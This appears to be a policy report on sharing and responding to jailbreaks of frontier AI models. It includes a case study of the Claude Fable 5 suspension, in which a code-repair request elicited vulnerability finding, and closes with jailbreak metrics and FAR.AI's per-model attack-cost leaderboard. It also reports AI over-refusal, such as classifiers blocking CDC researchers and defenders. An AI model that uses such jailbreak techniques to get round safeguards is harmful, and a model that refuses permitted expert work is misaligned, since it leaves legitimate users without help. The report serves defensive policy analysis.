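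- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, corrupted training data and other ways round a model's safeguards.
- Threats include the people who try to break into or manipulate models, and the methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

The Forum kept the list short so that the information would reach the technical teams who work on these problems. Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a classifier team could turn a competitor's jailbreak into training examples, and a red team could add it to its tests. Making a model more capable is not one of the nine. Without that limit, companies would probably hesitate to tell a rival what their models can do.

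The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests about cybersecurity or biology that could come from a legitimate user or an attacker. In May, the Forum said the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

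This is weak evidence that the agreement works well, because it comes from the organisation that runs the scheme and includes no figures. The Forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks its members shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, how many worked on a recipient's model, or how many led to a repair. A "collection of jailbreaks" could be a few serious new techniques or thousands of old prompts from the internet. Timing matters just as much, because a company that shares a jailbreak the day after finding it protects its competitors far better than one that waits until it has finished its own repair. The Forum could safely publish aggregate figures on all of this, since they wouldn't help an attacker.

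The agreement also leaves out companies that need the information. SpaceXAI is not among the six, although FAR.AI found its Grok 4.5 very cheap to jailbreak. Google DeepMind does take part, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better, so membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with AI companies that aren't members. In May it was still working on that and exploring what it could share with governments.

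Sharing everything would overwhelm the recipients. If each of the six companies sent the others 50 jailbreaks a month, each would receive 250, far more than a small unit could test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates can overload participants with information of little value, and that warnings can fail to reach the people who need them because nobody is responsible for receiving them. A unit should therefore grade its findings before sending them, say which models it has tested, and have a named person on duty to receive what others send.

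### Sharing, reporting and responding

Companies and legislators often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. The Forum distinguishes them as follows, with hypothetical examples added in the last row:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After a specific event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
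| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Usually a company tells an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let an authority oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |
| Example | One red team sends another a new jailbreak | A developer tells a regulator that criminals used a jailbreak in a serious attack | Staff block the jailbreak and close the criminals' accounts |

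Companies usually share information voluntarily, whereas reporting is usually a legal duty. The Forum fears that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report, and it wants near misses and other minor events to go through voluntary channels. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow. Still, the concern is reasonable, because many useful warnings are about jailbreaks that nobody has yet used to do harm.

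A law could deal with this by requiring companies to report serious incidents to a regulator whether or not they had told their competitors. Otherwise a company might describe a serious incident as "information sharing" to keep it from the regulator. Telling competitors about a minor incident would create no new duty to report it.

The Forum also objects to deadlines so short that a company must explain an incident before it has finished investigating. Legislators could instead require a brief notice first and a full explanation later. Finally, the Forum warns that a reporting rule doesn't guarantee that the authority has the staff to act on the reports. For jailbreaks, that staff must include specialists who can test what is reported.

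The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory reporting, but its members may soon face more of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Her party, the Democrats, won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026.

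### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cyber director. The order is about flaws in ordinary software and doesn't mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop companies and agencies from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

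The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it had already begun to take in and rank flaws. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that Gold Eagle collects flaws that AI has found and passes some of them to CERT/CC's VINCE platform for coordinated disclosure. The university institute that runs VINCE has to stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. This should make software companies more willing to trust it with their secrets.

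Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. Officials declined to name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). They also hadn't specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*). The announcement left open how long findings would stay confidential and whether software companies could tell their own customers about them (Mondaq, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*).

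A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts were still sceptical. They thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle could still limit the damage from a jailbreak that takes a long time to repair. If attackers were using a jailbroken model to find flaws in one kind of software, for example, Gold Eagle could prioritise patches for that software. But somebody would first have to tell its staff about the jailbreak, and the order doesn't give anyone that job.

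### CNAS's standing process for jailbreaks

CNAS wants the American testing centre, CAISI, to work with the NSA on two tasks. They would meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage, and they would run a permanent process for jailbreak reports with six steps:

1. Take in newly reported jailbreaks.
2. Reproduce each one, along with variants of it.
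3. Test it on models from across the industry.
4. Assess how serious it is.
5. Coordinate the sharing of information within the US government.
6. Authorise public disclosure in a way that keeps the security risk low.

The monthly meetings would help officials interpret individual reports. An official who already knows that specialists can break most leading models within hours will be less alarmed by a report that someone has broken another.

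The government would then match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. Possible measures range from patching one technique to withdrawing public access, with broader fixes to safeguards and identity checks on users in between. The process would only inform these decisions.

CNAS doesn't estimate how many people this would take. If each jailbreak needs testing on eight models and each test takes one person half a day, ten reports a month would take 40 working days, or about two full-time staff. If the process attracted 200 reports a month, as a popular bug bounty might, testing alone would take about 40 people, more than the whole centre employs. Minor reports would therefore need to be turned away or left to developers.

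The disclosure step is the least developed part of the proposal. A government can decide when its own agencies publish, but a researcher who has not signed an agreement could publish anyway. Researchers might also distrust a centre that the administration has stopped from publishing its own assessments. A fixed date for publishing general descriptions of repaired jailbreaks would help here too.

### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

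*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a new body through which companies and the government would share classified information with each other. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction.

She argues that each side has information the other lacks. Intelligence agencies may know which groups want biological weapons and where those groups are stuck. Companies can see what suspicious users ask their models. If they don't share this information, companies have to design their classifiers around guesses about what attackers need, and agencies may miss a threat that shows up in several companies' traffic.

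The center would share threat data every day, run classified tests of AI models, assess whether publishing certain scientific data would be dangerous, and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman would start with biology. Companies and agencies already have ways to share at least unclassified information about cyberattacks, which are common, but they have no comparable channel for biological attacks, which are rare. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

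The center would need secure buildings, classified computers and a core staff with security clearances. Companies and agencies could lend it more staff temporarily, and companies could share the cost. Company and government representatives would govern it together. It would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law. The proposal is modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings several intelligence agencies together and has legal rules for handling information about Americans.

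The two proposals differ more from each other, and from the schemes that already exist, than their names suggest:

| | Forum agreement | Gold Eagle | CNAS's process | Fusion center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed March 2025 | Launched July 2026 | Proposed June 2026 | Proposed July 2026 |
| Mandate | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Flaws in ordinary software | Reported jailbreaks | Classified and company threat data, starting with biology |
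| Staff | Members' technical teams | Government and industry engineers | CAISI and NSA, numbers not given | Cleared experts and temporary staff, numbers not given |
| Powers | Voluntary sharing, with limits on use | Coordinates repairs but can't order them | Grades jailbreaks and authorises disclosure | No law enforcement or foreign spying |
| Cost | Not published | Not published | No estimate | No estimate, but companies would share it |

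CNAS's process would do more to get a particular jailbreak fixed, because its staff would reproduce the jailbreak and find out which other models it affects. It could also start sooner and would almost certainly cost less, since both agencies already exist. The Fusion Center would be better at telling companies which misuse to worry about. If the government can afford only one at first, the CNAS process is probably the better choice for countering jailbreaks. The NSA could also contribute some classified knowledge to it.

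### Competition law and legal protection

When the largest AI companies pool information, competition authorities may suspect them of colluding. The Forum designed its legal and technical arrangements partly to comply with competition law, and the limits on how members may use the information presumably help. Hersman cites a 2014 joint policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department as a precedent for well-designed sharing. She also suggests combining anonymised data inside the center, so companies don't exchange it directly. The risk seems manageable if participants keep to technical subjects, because a jailbreak prompt reveals little about a company's prices or plans. An agreement to delay new models together would be much harder to defend.

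A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from some legal claims when they voluntarily share signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports.

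Companies could still share information if the law lapsed, but their lawyers would probably make them more cautious. Even if renewed, the law may not protect a company that shares a jailbreak for extracting advice on biological weapons, because Congress wrote it for cyberattacks. Legislators could remove the doubt by naming jailbreaks in the new definitions.

### Export controls and security clearances

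Export-control laws restrict information that could help others build weapons. A company that finds its model giving out such information may break the law if it sends the evidence to the wrong person, and could face criminal charges. Hersman warns that this makes it safer for companies to say nothing. She thinks that a formal body could help by establishing who may receive sensitive findings and how, but that Congress might also have to create a safe harbour like the one in the 2015 law.

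A company can share a jailbreak more safely by withholding the harmful answer it produced, such as weapons advice. A competitor needs the jailbreak prompt and a test question to check whether its own model is vulnerable, but it usually doesn't need the answer. Only the specialists who grade the jailbreak have to see it.

Security clearances restrict sharing further. The US government grants them slowly and, for this purpose, only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners and one, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Hersman accepts that few company employees will ever see the full intelligence, and suggests that officials could give someone a one-time briefing on a specific subject, lower a document's classification after a set time, or prepare a less secret version for wider use. An engineer might then learn which kind of request to watch for without learning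 which group is making it or how the government knows.

The less secret version could be too vague to use. A classifier team would learn nothing new from a warning like "Watch for suspicious questions about viruses." Each company's cleared employees should therefore include someone who understands classifiers well enough to say which details the engineers need.

Sharing with allies raises both problems again. Hersman thinks a jointly run international center would take too long to negotiate. She would instead build on the existing relationship between the US CAISI and the UK AISI, and perhaps later include Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

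### Fear of punishment

The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing soon loses its value if participants expect it to bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The suspension of Fable 5 gave them a reason to worry because, according to CNAS, it followed reports to officials that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. A developer that has seen a competitor's product suspended after such reports may hesitate to describe its own models' weaknesses to the government or to rivals.

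Hersman proposes a firewall to stop officials from using shared threat data to punish companies, and some liability protection for those that share in good faith. A bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* takes a similar approach. It would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including ones linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate, and its findings could not make anyone liable.

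A complete firewall would go too far. If a company reported that terrorists were using its model to make a weapon but refused to block them, officials couldn't reasonably ignore the report. A narrower rule would let the government use the information to stop a continuing danger, but not to fine the company for having had the weakness. The company should also remain liable for harm that the authorities can prove from other evidence. Otherwise, it could escape responsibility just by sharing first.

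### Users' privacy

A company that shares information about an attacker may also expose innocent customers. Hersman would have companies share only threat-related material, such as patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and answers, and evidence of foreign misuse, and not logs that identify users.

That limit protects privacy but makes it harder to follow an attacker from one company to the next. Two companies can't tell whether they have banned the same person unless they compare identifying details such as e-mail addresses or payment information. The jailbreak technique usually matters more to a safeguards team than the attacker's name, so companies can leave identities out of most reports. For the few cases that need them, the sharing agreement should specify who may request them, for what purpose, and how long the recipient may keep the data.

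Sharing can also spread one company's mistakes. Suppose a service has ten million users, 100 of them malicious, and its software catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,000 innocent people, who will make up more than nine in ten of the names on its list. If other companies closed accounts based on that list, a toxicologist could lose access to every leading model because one classifier wrongly flagged her work. Companies should therefore share an identity only after a person has reviewed the case, and recipients should check their own evidence before they ban anyone.

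## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon and Anthropic were both parties to the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement when Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Within days, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and met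 no objection.

Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found that an ordinary request to repair code could lead the model to identify security flaws it had refused to look for when asked directly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

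The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Officials say they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked earlier without calling the matter a national security threat.

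At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four days.

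Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier.

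### Two accounts of how serious it was

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises Sacks's main argument that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

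Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a small number of simple, previously known vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when it tested them. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Claude model.

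This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Almost any capable model can find an easy flaw, so a test on easy flaws can't show what Fable 5 would have done with harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the examples in the report. To find out, testers would have had to try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

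The exploit demonstration is also hard to describe as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", Anthropic's term for the unlocked behaviour. The list of uses that Anthropic published in July includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. The demonstration may have been harmless because every other model could write it, but the safeguard still failed to block it.

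The main outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report. According to Kahn (2026), *‘Fix this code’*, she concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that every defender needs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that called for an end to the controls and argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories were mostly defending access to the models rather than Anthropic's reading of the report. Moussouris wrote that they believed the report didn't justify hobbling defenders, "whatever the paper says".

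The government published much less. A Commerce spokesperson declined to comment on the letter of 12 June (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its technical evaluation and the standard of evidence it had applied (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The public learned the view of CAISI, Commerce's own testing centre, from Anthropic, which said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that its officials had treated as a danger. But Anthropic had an interest in relaying that opinion, and praise for the safeguards as a whole doesn't show how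 serious this one gap was.

Amazon said only that officials sometimes ask it for advice about security threats and that it keeps those conversations private. When Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the latest safeguards didn't give adversaries "significant new security capabilities", but she didn't say whether the earlier safeguards had.

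### What the 99% figure means

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

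The figure measures how well the classifier stops a technique that Anthropic had trained it to recognise. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much the testers varied their wording. The result is very weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop the next jailbreak, which may work differently. Sangfor's updates against earlier threats had likewise helped little against the next one.

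The new classifier also does not keep the answers in Amazon's report from attackers. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier therefore improves security only if the technique could have got something more dangerous out of Fable 5, which Anthropic denied.

Anthropic admitted that the classifier used in the repair also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards had activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Without a comparable number for July, outsiders can't tell how much useful work the repair prevents. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw, and that any attempt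 would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for the reported technique, but right about the effect on defenders. After the model returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop them.

### The case, task by task

| Task | What existed on 9 June | What people improvised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Thousands of hours of tests by Anthropic, governments and private testers | Amazon's tests, possibly at the government's request | Wider government access before release, and help from Amazon's red team |
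| Reporting | Direct contact between Amazon and Anthropic | Calls from company executives to senior officials | A public HackerOne programme and a team to watch for reports at all hours |
| Grading | No shared scale | A reviewer chosen by Anthropic, and arguments by telephone | Anthropic's draft CJS scale, then the Forum's framework |
| Fixing | Classifiers, with a weaker model to answer blocked requests | Withdrawal of both models | A new classifier, and a promise of immediate measures against the worst jailbreaks |
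| Sharing | The Forum's agreement between companies | Evidence that officials gave Anthropic only verbally | Promises to notify the government and share new safeguards |

The search for jailbreaks worked reasonably well. The tests before launch had looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, so Amazon's discovery of a narrow one doesn't contradict their result. Anthropic had also warned at launch that jailbreaks would probably turn up. Officials seem to have expected more than this, since Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

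Reporting broke down after the first step. Amazon told Anthropic, the company that could fix the flaw, but Kahn notes that it is unclear when. Officials had some reason to complain of delay if Anthropic had the report for two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, but almost none if it had the report for two hours. A reporting channel that records when each report arrives would have shown how long Anthropic had it.

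Grading was the weakest part. Anthropic got an expert opinion quickly by choosing Moussouris, but her involvement may have made matters worse. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether the code was dangerous, but a reviewer picked by one side during a dispute will have trouble persuading the other, so companies and officials need to agree on reviewers beforehand.

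Officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic might also have sent all requests to review or repair code to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. This would have inconvenienced programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. No published account mentions anyone proposing it. But withdrawal stopped the jailbreak within about a day of Jassy's call, while the lasting repair took more than two weeks. That speed would have mattered a great deal if the flaw had been as serious as officials believed.

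Information sharing failed in both directions. Companies warned officials by phone, and the officials then told Anthropic about the threat but gave it no written details. Anthropic had to work out that Amazon's report was probably the basis of the order.

### What Anthropic promised the government

On 30 June, Anthropic promised government testers early access, staff and computing power. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government of them. It will share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently, and will show officials its reports on misuse before publication. The company also agreed to take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House later launched as Gold Eagle, and to work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

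Lutnick's letter of the same day describes a stricter arrangement. According to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity, whereas the company's own announcement mentioned only "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns. Anthropic had also agreed to work on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. No law requires these commitments, but the company could lose its best products by breaking them.

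### Would a standing process have prevented the shutdown?

A standing process could have settled some of the facts in time. If testing the technique on one model takes a person half a day, eight testers could have tried it on eight models within the 24 hours that officials say they spent negotiating. By Friday afternoon both sides could have had the same written results, including whether the technique worked on harder flaws.

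But CAISI already existed, and its tests of Fable 5 seem to have had little influence on the decision. A permanent team with good evidence makes little difference if officials don't ask for that evidence or wait for it. Even the process that CNAS proposed after the episode would only advise officials.

The jailbreak also seems to have been only part of the reason for the order. The controls covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, and officials then let it return before Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter was the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Grading a jailbreak could not fully address that concern, because it is about who gets the model. Semafor reported that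 the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access, though Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list for Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. CyberScoop reports that Senator Warner questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic motivated the order. Sacks denied that it was connected to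 the earlier disputes.

Hostility to Anthropic doesn't fully explain the government's behaviour, because OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. An administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government first. It seems likely that officials wanted to control the release of all such models, and that the jailbreak gave them an urgent reason to act on Anthropic's model.

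The legal tool made the result more drastic than necessary. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export, and had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A rule based on nationality also made little sense as a response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the technique just as easily. A law that let officials restrict one function of a model for a few days would have given them a milder option. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

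A standing process would probably have produced a longer deadline and a narrower restriction, but it might not have kept Fable 5 online.

One official source told Axios that the shutdown would "have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. In a similar dispute, Anthropic could follow its new procedures exactly and still do less than officials demanded. The company promises immediate measures only once it has confirmed that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, and it considered this one minor. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a temporary measure that applies while they disagree about a jailbreak's severity.

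## Measuring whether a unit keeps pace

Anthropic took nearly three weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a repair, but attackers had less than four days to use the jailbreak because the model was offline for the rest of that time. Reporting only the repair time would make Anthropic look slow, while reporting only the exposure time would leave out the shutdown's effect on customers.

### What a unit can measure

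| Measure | Who publishes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak | UK AISI and some developers | It depends on the testers' skill, their access and luck |
| Money needed to find one | FAR.AI | It covers only the attacks in the tester's toolkit |
| Exposure time | Hardly anyone, because attackers hide the start | It leaves out jailbreaks that nobody noticed |
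| Time to fix | Companies, for single cases such as Fable 5 | A narrow patch is quick to make and easy to get around |
| Recurrence, the share of repaired jailbreaks that work again | Rarely anyone, though Sangfor retests old threats after each update | Replaying the original prompt misses reworded versions |
| False positives | Anthropic, for some classifiers | An average over all traffic hides heavy blocking in one field |
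| Misuse that reached the world | Companies, courts and journalists | Better detection produces more reported cases |

A developer can improve almost any of these figures by letting another get worse. If it blocks every question about viruses, experts will need much longer to find a biological jailbreak, but virologists will have to work without the model. The average false-positive rate may barely change, because virologists send few of the requests. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Those blocks would barely change a company-wide average, even though they could be among the most harmful mistakes.

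Some testers now combine the two kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on refusals. The first version of the index uses only common jailbreak techniques, so it can't show how a model would fare against specialists.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

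In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in about ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute links such progress to extra layers of defence and to companies' efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks quickly.

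The UK government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but one search of each model is weak evidence for that claim. The institute doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. It chose them to illustrate progress, and found much less progress on some other models and on subjects other than biology.

Luck also affects search times. Suppose a tester is equally likely to succeed in every hour of searching. If two models were equally hard to break, the search on the second would still take at least twice as long as the search on the first one time in three, and at least 40 times as long about one time in 41. The second model was therefore almost certainly harder to break, but two searches are too few to estimate how much harder.

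Anthropic's result from January 2026 is based on far more work. Testers in its paid programme spent over 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and nobody got full answers to every test question. If testers like these find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, this result implies with 95% confidence that they would need more than about 570 hours on average to find one.

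Even these testers got partial answers from one of the systems, and the 570-hour figure applies only to people who work as they did. Experts outside the programme had already broken an earlier variant, and a month later UK AISI published its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

The institute's next published result was for computer crime. The Decoder reports that the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which took six hours to develop in April 2026, worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, and also worked when the model carried out multi-step tasks as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so outsiders don't know whether the repair held.

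OpenAI released GPT-5.6, whose largest version is called Sol, in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's most robust yet. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of the system card by the security vendor Penligent, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked through long agentic tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks.

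The institute's staff took six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber attacks and "hours" to break GPT-5.6's. The safeguards may have improved even though the times are similar, because the staff had spent the intervening months getting better at their work and could reuse what they had learned from the earlier model. If attackers improve and still need just as long, the defenders have kept pace. A developer could separate the effect of better safeguards from that of better attackers by asking the same testers to attack an old model again with their current methods. If they now broke GPT-5.5 in one hour and GPT-5.6 in six, OpenAI's safeguards would have improved a lot.

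The seven-hour search from 2025 shouldn't go on the same graph as these figures, because it was for a biological jailbreak. Companies usually defend biology most heavily, so the average search time across all subjects could fall just because testers switched from biology to cyber.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Expert searches are too expensive to repeat on every model. FAR.AI automated a simpler test for its July 2026 leaderboard. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

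The researchers tested the attacks in three stages to save money. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. If it worked on at least half the requests in a subject, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, on a full set of 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one subject.

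| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5. The expert hadn't adapted them to any particular model, so someone who did would probably find more. The random attacks had already exposed the same weak subjects on each model, which suggests that a cheap automated test is a reasonable way to decide where to send scarce specialists.

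The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a working attack by random search, not the amount FAR.AI spent. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker choosing at random would then need to try more than 330 on average, and FAR.AI estimates the cost from that number. The bound is the same for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest.

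The lower prices also depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5. An appendix to the full paper gives $206 for an attacker who wants statistical proof that the jailbreak is reliable, and $954 for one who skips the quick first screening. All the methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

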